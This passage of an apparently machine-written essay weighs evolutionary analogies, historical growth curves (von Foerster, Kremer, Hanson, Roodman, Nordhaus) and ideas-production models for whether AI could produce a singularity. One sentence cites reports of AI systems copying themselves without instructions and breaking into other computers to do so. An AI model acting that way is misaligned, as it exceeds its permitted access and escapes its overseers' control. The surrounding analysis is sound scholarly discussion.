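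Transmissible cancers are also transitions of this kind. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes tumours in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish whose cells spread from one animal to another. Each began as part of an animal's body and became a separate lineage with its own mutations and natural selection. They are good evidence that something an organism produces can start to evolve independently of it, although dog tumours still need dogs as hosts.

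Even human culture has not displaced genes. According to the blog nonzerosum.games, a new layer of evolution usually needs the layer beneath it to stay intact. If so, machines would have to keep people alive for at least as long as they depended on them. Cairns-Smith described a possible case in which the older layer became unnecessary, but nobody knows whether it happened.

New and old replicators can also merge. In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight "major transitions in evolution", changes in how living things store and transmit information. In many of them, things that had reproduced separately could later reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. The complex cells of animals and plants, for example, probably began when a bacterium came to live inside another microbe.

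The last transition on the list, from primate societies to human societies with language, does not fit that pattern, because people who talk to one another still have children separately. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025) recounts that critics faulted the list for this lack of unity. Of the major transitions, this exception is the one that most resembles the arrival of AI.

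Biologists who apply the framework to AI disagree about the likely outcome. In *Information in the Biosphere* (2016), Michael Gillings, Martin Hilbert and Darrell Kemp argued that digital information could compete with biological information or combine with it in a "superorganism" that divides the work. Rainey and Michael Hochberg have since argued that humans and AI could become a single evolutionary individual. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology calls this idea speculative in *Between Cooperation and Convergence*. If humans and AI did merge, there might be no separate population of machines to overtake people.

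### Are memes really replicators?

Dawkins admitted that he was "on shaky ground" about how accurately people copy memes. A scientist who passes on an idea usually changes it, as he had done with the ideas of the biologist Robert Trivers. The boundaries between memes are also unclear, since a symphony could count as one meme, four, or as many as it has memorable phrases. He suggested defining a meme as what all versions of an idea have in common, so that two biologists who explain Darwin's theory differently still share the same meme.

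Many specialists in cultural evolution are unconvinced. Blackmore reports that Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, two leading researchers in the field, deny that cultural variants are replicators at all. In Evolving Thoughts' *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (2009), a writer whose first papers were about memes says he began to lose faith in them as he thought about how culture evolves. In *Memetics does provide a useful way*, Blackmore replies to such critics that memes plainly exist, and that the more important questions are whether they behave as replicators and whether the concept leads to new insights.

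These objections weaken the forecast less than they might seem to, because culture accumulates improvements much faster than genes do, whether or not it comes in units that people copy accurately. But if culture is not a replicator, the history of life contains no clear case of a new replicator overtaking an old one. Anyone using the analogy then has to explain what made culture so fast and show that AI shares that feature.

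### People choose which AI models to copy

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey describes today's language models as persisting without having offspring. Developers retrain a model and keep whatever improved it, which resembles the inheritance of acquired characteristics more than natural selection. This makes progress faster than blind mutation would, but dependent on the people who do the retraining.

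An experiment in Rainey (2023), *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, shows how much outside selection can matter. His laboratory put equal numbers of red and green bacteria in each of 60 small wells, so that each mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours the researchers threw out half the mixtures and used each survivor to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over after 35 rounds, but when they kept the mixtures closest to yellow, both colours persisted.

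Rainey used the experiment to argue that outside rules could make humans and AI evolve as a unit. For instance, a law might require parents to copy the contents of their AI devices onto their children's devices. The result also applies to AI models on their own. As long as people decide which models to keep, the models that spread are those that people find useful, which may not be the ones that would spread best if left alone.

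Szathmáry, Viktor Müller and Luc Steels think this control could fail. In their 2026 paper on "evolvable AI" (abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*), they suggest that such systems could bring about a new major transition, and they propose restricting replication. They distinguish a "breeder" setting, in which people control which systems reproduce, from an "ecosystem" setting, in which nobody does. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but say that regulators need a measurable way to tell when a system has crossed from one to the other.

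Another critic, Boudry, agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous but thinks the paper overstates how close it is. He compares today's systems to domesticated animals. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite reports that AI systems have copied themselves without explicit instructions and have broken into other computers to do so. They concede that this is not yet a result of evolution. Evolution would require the copies to vary and the variants that spread best to keep spreading over many generations. The reports show that machines can do the copying, which is only one of Blackmore's three conditions.

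### Does faster evolution produce greater intelligence?

Natural selection favours whatever spreads, and for most organisms that has not been a large brain. Bacteria can go through 70 generations in a day and have been evolving for more than three billion years without becoming intelligent. Influenza viruses change so fast that vaccines need regular updating, but they have no minds. Computer viruses also spread well without being intelligent.

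A merger of humans and machines would not necessarily be more intelligent. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that many biological collectives evolve as units without forming a single mind. Shi thinks that to form a new mind, the parts would have to share and revise their picture of events, and nobody has shown this happening in any combination of a person and an AI system.

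Replicator theory therefore gives no reason by itself to expect superintelligence. The better reason is that developers deliberately select AI models for their ability to do intellectual work. If that selection continues, it favours greater intelligence, which natural selection usually does not. The forecast then depends on what companies want and how quickly they can achieve it, and the history of genes and memes is little help in predicting either.

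### Chimpanzees and humans

The best-known evolutionary argument for a fast takeoff compares humans with chimpanzees. Their ancestors separated about six or seven million years ago, or roughly a quarter of a million human generations. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same overall structure. Yet humans have built cities and spacecraft, while chimpanzees use sticks and stones as tools.

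In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) and elsewhere, Eliezer Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that fairly small changes to a brain can have enormous effects. The step from apes to people who could land on the Moon did not require a brain a thousand times as large or a new design. AI developers might likewise make a modest improvement to a system of limited use and find that it can suddenly do science.

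Paul Christiano answered this argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, pointing out that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and raising young in a forest rather than for technological ability. The gap between chimpanzees and humans is much smaller at those tasks. Because selection had never worked directly on technological ability, small changes could make a huge difference to it. Once human ancestors began to benefit from tools and shared knowledge, selection started to favour the ability to use them, and that ability improved quickly.

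AI developers, by contrast, try to make useful systems at every stage. If an easy change would make today's models much better at science, many companies have a strong reason to look for it now. Christiano therefore expects developers to find such improvements one after another, with each system only somewhat better than the last. He still expects change to be very fast by the ordinary standards of economic growth.

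Christiano's reply seems right about any ability that developers can measure and sell, but less convincing about abilities they can't test well. Companies can easily check whether a model writes working code, while finding out whether it chooses promising research problems takes years. An ability like that could stay weak while test scores rose, then improve sharply once somebody found a way to train it. His reply makes a large jump less likely but doesn't rule one out.

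Other explanations of the gap give less weight to individual cleverness. In *Evolution and Memes*, Blackmore traces it to imitation, which let each generation build on what earlier ones had learned. She thinks brains grew large because people had to choose what to imitate. If so, much of the difference between a chimpanzee and an engineer comes from knowledge accumulated over thousands of years. Language models already train on a great deal of that knowledge, so they cannot gain it a second time. They could still benefit from sharing what they learn more directly than people can.

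### Possibility, date and likelihood

Earlier transitions between replicators show that a process can produce something that changes much faster than the process itself. Biological evolution had no foresight, yet it produced people who now alter genes on purpose. Nobody can reasonably dismiss the idea of machines overtaking people by claiming that nothing like it has ever happened.

Past transitions between replicators don't show when the next one will happen. More than three billion years passed between the first DNA and human culture, but one interval isn't enough to establish a trend. Some writers plot longer lists of evolutionary milestones to look for a pattern, but the result depends on which milestones they choose.

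Past transitions also don't give a speed, because that depends on when we say a transition began. The oldest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old, writing is about 5,000 years old, and electronic computers are less than a century old. The cultural transition looks slow if it began with stone tools, even though it sped up later, and sudden if it began with writing.

To estimate how likely a machine takeover is, we would need to know how often new replicators have appeared and what happened each time. Culture of some kind has appeared in songbirds, whales, monkeys and apes, but it has transformed the world only once, in humans.

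## Do long-run growth curves point to a singularity?

Unlike the history of replicators, a growth curve can supply a date. Estimates of world population and output go back thousands of years, and several authors have fitted curves to them that reach infinity within the lifetime of people now alive. The best known of these dates was Friday, 13 November 2026, calculated in *Doomsday* (1960) by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. On that day the world had a little over 8 billion people. Researchers marked the date with a conference in Vienna, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026).

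### Von Foerster's equation

Biologists often assume that crowding slows growth, as it does among fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that people are different. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at keeping itself alive, and its growth rate may rise with its size. This assumption produces singular growth. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got:

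N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The margins of error were 5.5 years on the date, 0.009 on the exponent and 0.14 × 10¹¹ on the constant in the numerator. The population estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent. Because the exponent is almost 1, the population almost doubles each time the number of years remaining halves. The exact day, 13 November, was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, as Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*.

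The table compares the formula's results with the real population. The real figures up to 1990 are those used in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993).

| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | about 7.8 |

For thirty years the real population was slightly ahead of the curve. It fell behind in about 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), but the growth rate had stopped rising long before that. The curve implied that annual growth would rise from 1.5 percent in 1960 to 2.7 percent in 1990. Real growth was 2.0 percent a year in the 1960s and had slipped to 1.8 percent by the 1980s. For about 25 years after the growth rate began to fall, anyone who checked only the total population would have thought the formula was still working.

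The demographer Dalkhat Ediev explains why the population formula failed in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*. Population had grown quickly mainly because fewer people died, especially children, and once child mortality was low it could not fall much further. People almost everywhere also came to want about two children. The birth rate is now less than half what it was in 1960. Limits on fertility would have stopped the curve anyway, because a year before the predicted date the formula has the population growing by 99 percent a year, and every woman of childbearing age would need to have roughly four babies a year.

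Later authors have refitted the curve and got different dates for the singularity. *Hominid evolution* (2010) put it at about 2040, and Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, at 2052, give or take ten years. Yakovenko gets 2030, but finds that his curve fits only the years from 1700 to 2000. Before 1700 the population followed a slower curve, and since 2000 it has fallen below this one. He therefore expects the population to peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 instead of reaching a singularity. The United Nations already estimates about 8.3 billion for 2026, though its figures run slightly higher than the World Bank series he used.

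Dates from such fits are unreliable even when the curve is right. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, with the population figures of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) concludes that the statistical error makes it almost impossible to estimate a reliable date. It also notes that growth no longer reaches infinity if it happens in steps, as it does from one generation to the next, because a finite number of finite steps cannot add up to infinity.

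### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster's team had no economic theory of why a larger population should grow faster. The economist Michael Kremer supplied one in 1993:

1. Any number of people can use an idea once someone has had it, so the cost of inventing something doesn't depend on how many will use it.
2. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people.
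3. For most of history, better technology led to more people rather than richer ones. Population grew until income per person was back where it started.
4. So population also grows at a rate proportional to its size.

The third step uses a simple production function in which output is A × p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is population, and α is less than 1 because the amount of land is fixed. Income per person is then A × p^(α−1). For income per person to stay constant, population has to grow 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, or three times as fast if α is two-thirds. Since technology grows at a rate g × p, population grows at a rate g × p/(1−α), which is von Foerster's equation with an exponent of exactly 1.

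Kremer tested the model on 37 periods going back a million years. If technology improved for reasons unrelated to population, the number of people at the start of a period would not predict how fast they multiplied. In the main regression, each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about 0.52 percentage points higher. The link is hard to dismiss, but its size is uncertain, because the estimate rose to 1.11 points when Kremer used only 11 evenly spaced observations.

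He also compared societies that had no contact with one another after the last ice age, when rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World. Those with more land, and therefore more people at the start, had faster technological change. This helps to rule out that technological change simply speeds up with time. But there were only a handful of these societies, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals.

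In Kremer's full model, unlike in von Foerster's equation, population growth slows without famine or collapse. Technology eventually improves faster than people can multiply, so incomes rise, and above a certain income people have fewer children. Kremer knew about the slowdown when he built the model, so he was explaining it rather than forecasting it.

All such work relies on weak early figures. Kremer's population estimates before 200 BC are based on archaeology and anthropology, not censuses. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that the data are too poor to show steady acceleration before modern times. The industrial revolution could have been one large jump between two periods of roughly steady growth.

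### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson (2000) took the idea of jumps further, describing the history of world output as a series of modes, each with its own constant doubling time. Growth is exponential within a mode and speeds up only when a new mode takes over.

| Mode | Doubling time of output | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 224,000 years | – |
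| Farming | about 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 6.3 years | about 145 times |
| Next mode, if the speed-ups repeat | about 9 to 16 days | 145 to 250 times |

The date of the next transition comes from a similar assumption, that the economy will grow by about as much during the industrial mode as it did during earlier ones. If so, the transition is due within a century or so. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson expects it to take less than five years, after which the economy would double every month or faster. The curve doesn't show what would cause the transition, though machines that can replace workers are an obvious candidate.

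Three modes provide only two speed-ups, which is very little evidence for predicting a third. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is also doubtful, because Hanson's fitted curve approaches that rate but the world economy has not reached it. Hanson says in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* that output had doubled about every 15 years over the previous century, roughly 60 times faster than under farming. Another 60-fold speed-up from 15 years would make the next doubling time three months instead of two weeks.

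Output has since moved away from the six-year figure. Paul Christiano's blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: about 1,000, 600 and 200 years, then 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last of them ending in 1975. The next doubling took about 20 years, and the current one is taking longer still.

### Roodman's model with chance in it

Fitting a smooth curve to history treats every plague or boom as a brief departure from a fixed path. In 2020, David Roodman, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, built a model in which such events have lasting effects. If a war makes the world poorer, later growth starts from the lower level. The model can produce steady growth, acceleration or decline, and the data determine which is most likely. When Roodman fitted it to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BC, it projected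 accelerating growth, with output becoming infinite at a median date of 2047.

Roodman took the result as a sign that the economy is less stable than it looks, not as a forecast of infinite output. He also took it as a sign that a model in which output depends only on past output must leave something out, such as natural resources. Growth since the 1970s has been slower than his model predicts. He has acknowledged that with data this bad, advanced statistics may add little to a verbal argument.

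The studies by Kremer, Hanson and Roodman are less independent than they look. Hanson used output figures from the historian Brad De Long, who filled gaps by assuming that a link between income and population growth observed from about 1850 to 1950 also held at other times. De Long's population figures came largely from the sources that Kremer used, and Roodman's early output figures also depend on population estimates. If the population estimates wrongly show acceleration, the error affects all three studies.

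An earlier curve for output has already missed its predicted date. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds that world output from the year 1 to 1973 almost perfectly follows a steeper curve than von Foerster's, in which output is inversely proportional to the square of the years remaining before the singularity. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* mentions an estimate that put the singularity for output per person in 2005. Some people connected that date with the 2008 financial crisis, but the paper calls the timing a coincidence.

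### Kurzweil and Modis

The inventor Ray Kurzweil extends the pattern beyond population and the economy. According to his "law of accelerating returns", set out in a 2001 essay and his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, evolution and technology both speed up because each stage uses the tools the previous stage produced. A particular technology eventually reaches its limits, but a new one takes over. Computing, for example, moved from mechanical parts to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045.

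His best-known evidence is a chart of milestones, from the first life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next. Both are logarithmic, so each step along an axis multiplies the time by ten. The points fall close to a straight line, with shorter gaps between milestones nearer the present.

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who had collected such lists of milestones, objects that the result depends on what the compiler chooses to include. The personal computer counts as one milestone, and so does the appearance of complex cells, which took more than a billion years. Kurzweil plotted 15 lists from different sources to answer the charge that he had picked convenient events. But if all the compilers remember recent events better than distant ones, their lists will agree for that reason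 alone.

Kurzweil's axes make the problem worse. Suppose someone lists the important events in her family's history, and they happened 90, 30, 10, 3 and 1 years ago. The gaps between them are 60, 20, 7 and 2 years, each about two-thirds of the time from the earlier event to the present. On Kurzweil's axes they form an almost straight line, and if it continues, infinitely many important events will have happened by the end of today. A relative who made a similar list in 1950 would have found the same line ending in 1950.

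Modis also argues that natural growth follows S-curves, which start out like exponentials and then level off. In the standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling the process has reached. At 10 percent of the ceiling, growth is only 10 percent slower than it would be on the exponential, so early data are almost useless for estimating the ceiling. Modis found that an S-curve also fitted his milestones, and on that curve the pace of change was near its peak at the end of the twentieth century.

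Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve but claims that another technology always takes over. This has happened several times in computing, but a chart of past technologies can't guarantee that the current one will have a successor. Modis has to explain why everything should share a single ceiling, which his milestones can't show.

### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus asked what the economy would look like on its way to a singularity. He used "singularity" to mean very rapid growth, such as 20 percent a year, and not necessarily infinite output. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) criticises him for not separating the two, though the difference might matter little to people living through 20 percent growth.

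In Nordhaus's theory, the outcome depends on how easily computers can replace other things. If firms need a worker for every new machine, the supply of workers soon limits growth. If machines can replace workers well enough, output can grow as fast as firms add machines. On the consumers' side, spending would have to move towards information products as they became cheaper. Nordhaus published his tests in a 2015 working paper and again in 2021, using data from before the current AI boom. The main ones were:

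| Sign of an approaching singularity | Did he find it? |
|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards products whose prices fall fastest | No |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No |
| Capital, such as machines and buildings, receives a rising share of income | Yes |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No |
| Computers and software make up a rising share of capital | Yes |
| Wage growth speeds up | No |

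Nordhaus tests for rising wages because in his model some work still needs people, and each worker has more and more machines to work with. Pay therefore rises quickly, even though machines replace some workers and labour's share of total income shrinks.

Two signs were present but changing slowly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports his conclusion that growth of 20 percent a year was a century or more away. That projection assumes the slow trends continue, so it would miss a sudden improvement in what machines can do. The failed tests are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way when he wrote, but weaker evidence that none would begin in the following decades.

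Nobody appears to have repeated the full set of tests on data from the AI boom. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) says that direct estimates of AI's effect on productivity growth, or on capital's share of income, remain scarce. It cites a rise of about 5.5 percentage points in that share in advanced economies between 1980 and 2014, before modern language models existed, so a further rise would not be clear evidence of AI's effect. A rise in the share of computers in capital would not be clear evidence either, because companies can spend heavily on data centres long before anyone knows whether the machines will replace much labour. Faster productivity growth would be more convincing than a rise in either share.

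Economic theory can't settle the matter without such data. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which AI learns from the data that the economy generates, and finds that output becomes infinite in finite time even if extra data become much less useful. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that if machines and workers mainly complement each other, adding machines alone can't sustain long-run growth. Each result follows from its model's assumptions, so the disagreement is about which assumptions describe the real economy.

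### Why growth slowed, and whether AI could speed it up again

More than one explanation may fit the same historical growth curve. Kremer showed that his population data would look much the same if people had no effect on invention and existing technology alone led to more technology. He needed other evidence to reject that explanation, which implied that the growth rate of technology should have risen eightfold when technology doubled after the Second World War. It did not rise by anything close to that much.

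Without a mechanism to explain a curve, we also can't tell when it will stop applying. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung, illustrates this by extending Japan's current rate of population decline to the whole world, which would have the last person disappear on 5 May 3108. He urges the same caution about AI, where progress may be rapid without accelerating forever.

Kremer's mechanism explains the slowdown after about 1960. Once people in richer countries began to have fewer children, better technology still raised output but no longer increased the number of inventors as quickly as before. Growth could therefore stop accelerating even if more inventors still meant more ideas.

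If AI systems can do the work of inventors, extra output could again lead to more invention, because companies could spend it on computers to run more of these systems, whatever happens to the birth rate. *The Economics of p(doom)* argues for faster growth on the grounds that computing power per person can keep growing, while the number of brains per person cannot. On this view, the slowdown since 1960 is weak evidence against a future acceleration, because it came from a limit on the number of people.

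But the long-run curves don't show whether or when AI will be able to do this work, or whether extra machine researchers would find ideas faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find. Kremer's data cover a period when people did all the inventing, and for most of that time hardly anyone did research for a living.

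## When does AI that improves AI accelerate, and when does it slow down?

Economists have an equation, called an ideas production function, for the contest between growing research effort and ideas that get harder to find. Writers on AI mostly use a version that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. For AI it can stand for algorithmic efficiency. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers at work, and dA/dt is the rate at which A rises. The constant δ sets how productive each researcher is at the start. The two exponents do most of the work:

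- λ (lambda) measures duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a day. If λ is 0.6, they make only about 1.5 times as much, because some of them try the same things or wait for one another.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed group of researchers improves the technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time the technology doubles.

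When β is above 0, steady percentage growth needs ever more research. Each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β, and each doubling of R multiplies it by 2^λ. These effects cancel if A doubles λ/β times for every doubling of R. That ratio is the returns to software research:

r = λ ÷ β

Researchers usually measure r against cumulative effort, meaning all the work done so far. If effort grows by a constant percentage each year, the total doubles as often as the effort itself, so r is the same whether it is measured against cumulative or current effort.

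Ideas can get much harder to find even when r is high. Chip research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so firms had to double their research effort a little over four times to keep progress going at the same rate. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in that period, so r was about 5.

### When machines do the research

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. Putting A in place of R, and collecting the constants into k, gives:

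dA/dt = k × A^λ × A^(1−β) = k × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of k × A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, which means r is above 1, the growth rate rises with A and progress accelerates. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, progress slows down. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2. The second doubling needs 1.41 times as much work as the first, but twice as many researchers are available, so it takes about 8.5 months. With λ = 1 and β = 2, r is 0.5. The second doubling then needs four times as much work, so even with twice as many researchers it takes 24 months.

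| Efficiency, compared with the start | Months needed if r = 2 | Months needed if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 | 12 |
| 4 times | 20.5 | 36 |
| 8 times | 26.5 | 84 |
| 16 times | 30.7 | 180 |
| 32 times | 33.7 | 372 |
| 1,024 times | 39.7 | 12,276 |

When r is 2, the doubling times shrink from 12 months to 8.5, 6, 4.2 and so on. They add up to about 41 months, at which point efficiency in the equation becomes infinite. When r is 0.5, the doublings take 12, 24, 48 months and so on, and efficiency rises by the same amount every year.

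r determines whether progress speeds up, but not by how much. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.15, r is still 2, but each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the last, and the series of doublings ends after about ten years instead of three and a half.

In the model, the workforce of machines grows but all the machines are equally clever, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the machines could also work on making their successors cleverer.

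### Estimates of r

Economists can try to measure r now, while human researchers still do much of the work, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In March 2025, Eth and Davidson collected such estimates in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and concluded that r for AI software is probably above 1.

Most of Eth and Davidson's figures come from the research organisation Epoch AI, but they made the last estimate in the table themselves. For image recognition, Epoch AI measured how fast the computation needed for training fell, and measured research effort by the number of people publishing on computer vision and deep learning. Its median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4.

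| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, computation needed for training | 1.4 |
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), data needed | 1.6 |
| Programs that test whether logical conditions can all hold at once | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method for finding the best plan within limits | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The figure of 4 for algorithms in general is especially rough. It comes from dividing the typical algorithm's yearly improvement on large problems, 28 percent, by the yearly growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates, about 7 percent.

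Chess is the only field in the table with a central estimate below 1, and its data are unusually good. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes the chess program Stockfish as a rare case with frequent measurements of progress. However, the chess programs in the study did not rely on deep learning, the method behind today's AI.

For AI as a whole, Eth and Davidson put r at roughly 1 to 4. They adjusted the figures upwards because developers also improve models after the main training run, and better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper to run. They thought each consideration could increase r by up to a factor of two. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, has separate estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, whose ranges also fall on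 both sides of 1.

These numbers make acceleration plausible but don't establish it. Counting authors is a crude way to measure research because it ignores how good the researchers are and how much computing power they have. The hardware available for experiments grew enormously over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the added hardware.

Progress could still be fast at first if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson imagine that software doubles in a month when AI takes over the research. If r is 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times better in under a year. They consider this roughly similar to recent yearly progress from hardware and software combined. If r is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

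### How many years of progress in one?

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate how large such a burst of progress would be. They start from AI that can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast as a person, and they assume hardware stays fixed from then on.

They also separate research effort into AI labour (L) and computing power for experiments (C), so that R = L^α × C^(1−α). Only the labour grows when software improves. This changes the returns to λα/β, and the basic model is the case in which α is 1. They then ran many simulations with values drawn from these ranges:

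| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of more AI labour on the pace of progress, λα | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In about 60 percent of the simulations, more than three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in about 40 percent it happened within four months. More than ten years of progress happened within one year in about 20 percent of the simulations, and within four months in about 10 percent. A year of progress is the amount that better hardware and software together have recently produced in a year. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of it to software, so three years of overall progress require six years of software progress.

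The 60 percent figure depends heavily on the initial speed-up. If software progress became eight times as fast and then stayed at that speed without accelerating further, one year would still bring eight years of software progress, equal to four years of overall progress.

At the median values, which correspond to λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, progress accelerates very little. Each doubling takes about 97 percent as long as the last. The returns also shrink as software approaches its limits. After a sixth of the possible doublings, they fall below 1 and progress starts to slow.

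#### Where the numbers come from

Davidson and Houlden based their estimate of the initial speed-up in software progress partly on a survey of five AI researchers. The researchers' direct answers implied that progress would be about 10 times as fast, but their separate estimates for each source of the speed-up implied 28 times. A calculation from the model gives 15 times. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and having each of them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Faster thinking helps more because it doesn't duplicate effort. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because less capable AI would already have made the easiest improvements.

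Their median for r started from Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition and went through five adjustments:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer look for easy gains at ever larger scales of hardware | 1.7 |
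| Returns get worse in the years before AI takes over | 1.2 |

Each adjustment involves judgement, and small changes can move the result above or below 1. For the doubling from 1.4 to 2.8, Davidson and Houlden had one set of evidence that suggested multiplying by 1.7 and another that suggested 2.5. They gave more weight to the lower figure and settled on 2. If they had used 1.7 and changed nothing else, their final estimate would have been about 1.0. The median therefore gives little reason to favour acceleration over a steady pace, although the wide range around it is consistent with either.

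The limits of software are even less certain. Davidson and Houlden guess that training the first fully automated researchers will take 100 to a million times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning, and that the best possible methods could improve on the brain by a further factor of 10,000 to 10 billion. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of them accepted the criticism that this range was too narrow and that a wider one would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

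### How long does one round of improvement take?

In the equations so far, every improvement helps with research as soon as someone finds it. In practice, AI improves in rounds. Researchers find a better method, train a new model with it, test the model and then use it to work on the next improvement. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, and in August 2026 he showed that it determines whether growth can be singular.

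He compares the process to the screech of a microphone placed near its own speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel from the speaker to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length. The steps are too short for people to notice, and an equation for smooth growth describes the rise well. For AI, a step could last months or years.

If every round takes at least some fixed time, then, as with human generations, only a finite number fit in before any given date, and growth cannot be singular however large the improvements become. Singular growth needs two things at once:

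1. The lengths of all the rounds, even infinitely many of them, add up to a finite time.
2. The improvements from those rounds add up to infinity.

Rounds of 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on meet the first condition, because their total is 24 months. Rounds of 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 months and so on, where the nth round takes 12/n months, do not meet it. They also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their total grows without limit. The second condition is much easier to meet. If the rounds shorten quickly enough, adding one unit of ability in each round is enough.

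Setting a minimum length for each round of improvement changes the earlier case in which r is 2. Suppose each doubling of efficiency is one round, and no round can take less than three months. The first five doublings take 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months, as before, but every later doubling also takes three months. At 41 months, when efficiency reaches infinity in the original equation, it is 128 times its starting level. It reaches 1,024 times after about 49 months, nine months later than without the minimum, and keeps growing 16-fold a year.

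Growth can also keep accelerating even if the rounds stop getting shorter. Suppose every round takes three months, and the first doubles ability, the second triples it, the third quadruples it, and so on. Ability rises 120-fold after one year and 362,880-fold after two. It eventually overtakes any exponential curve, but it never becomes infinite.

The basic equation cannot produce growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote. Ord's doubly exponential growth is a narrow exception that needs an equation of a different form, dA/dt = A × log(A). Once Ord includes a minimum length for each round, such growth becomes the normal result and occurs whenever the gain per round rises more than in proportion to ability.

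A rising growth rate is therefore not enough to show that a singularity is coming. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, it could continue that pattern forever without reaching infinity. An r above 1 over a few years is not enough either, because later growth depends on whether the returns hold up and how short the rounds can become. Ord suggests that AI companies might have to report their generation times.

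#### What a minimum does to the forecasts
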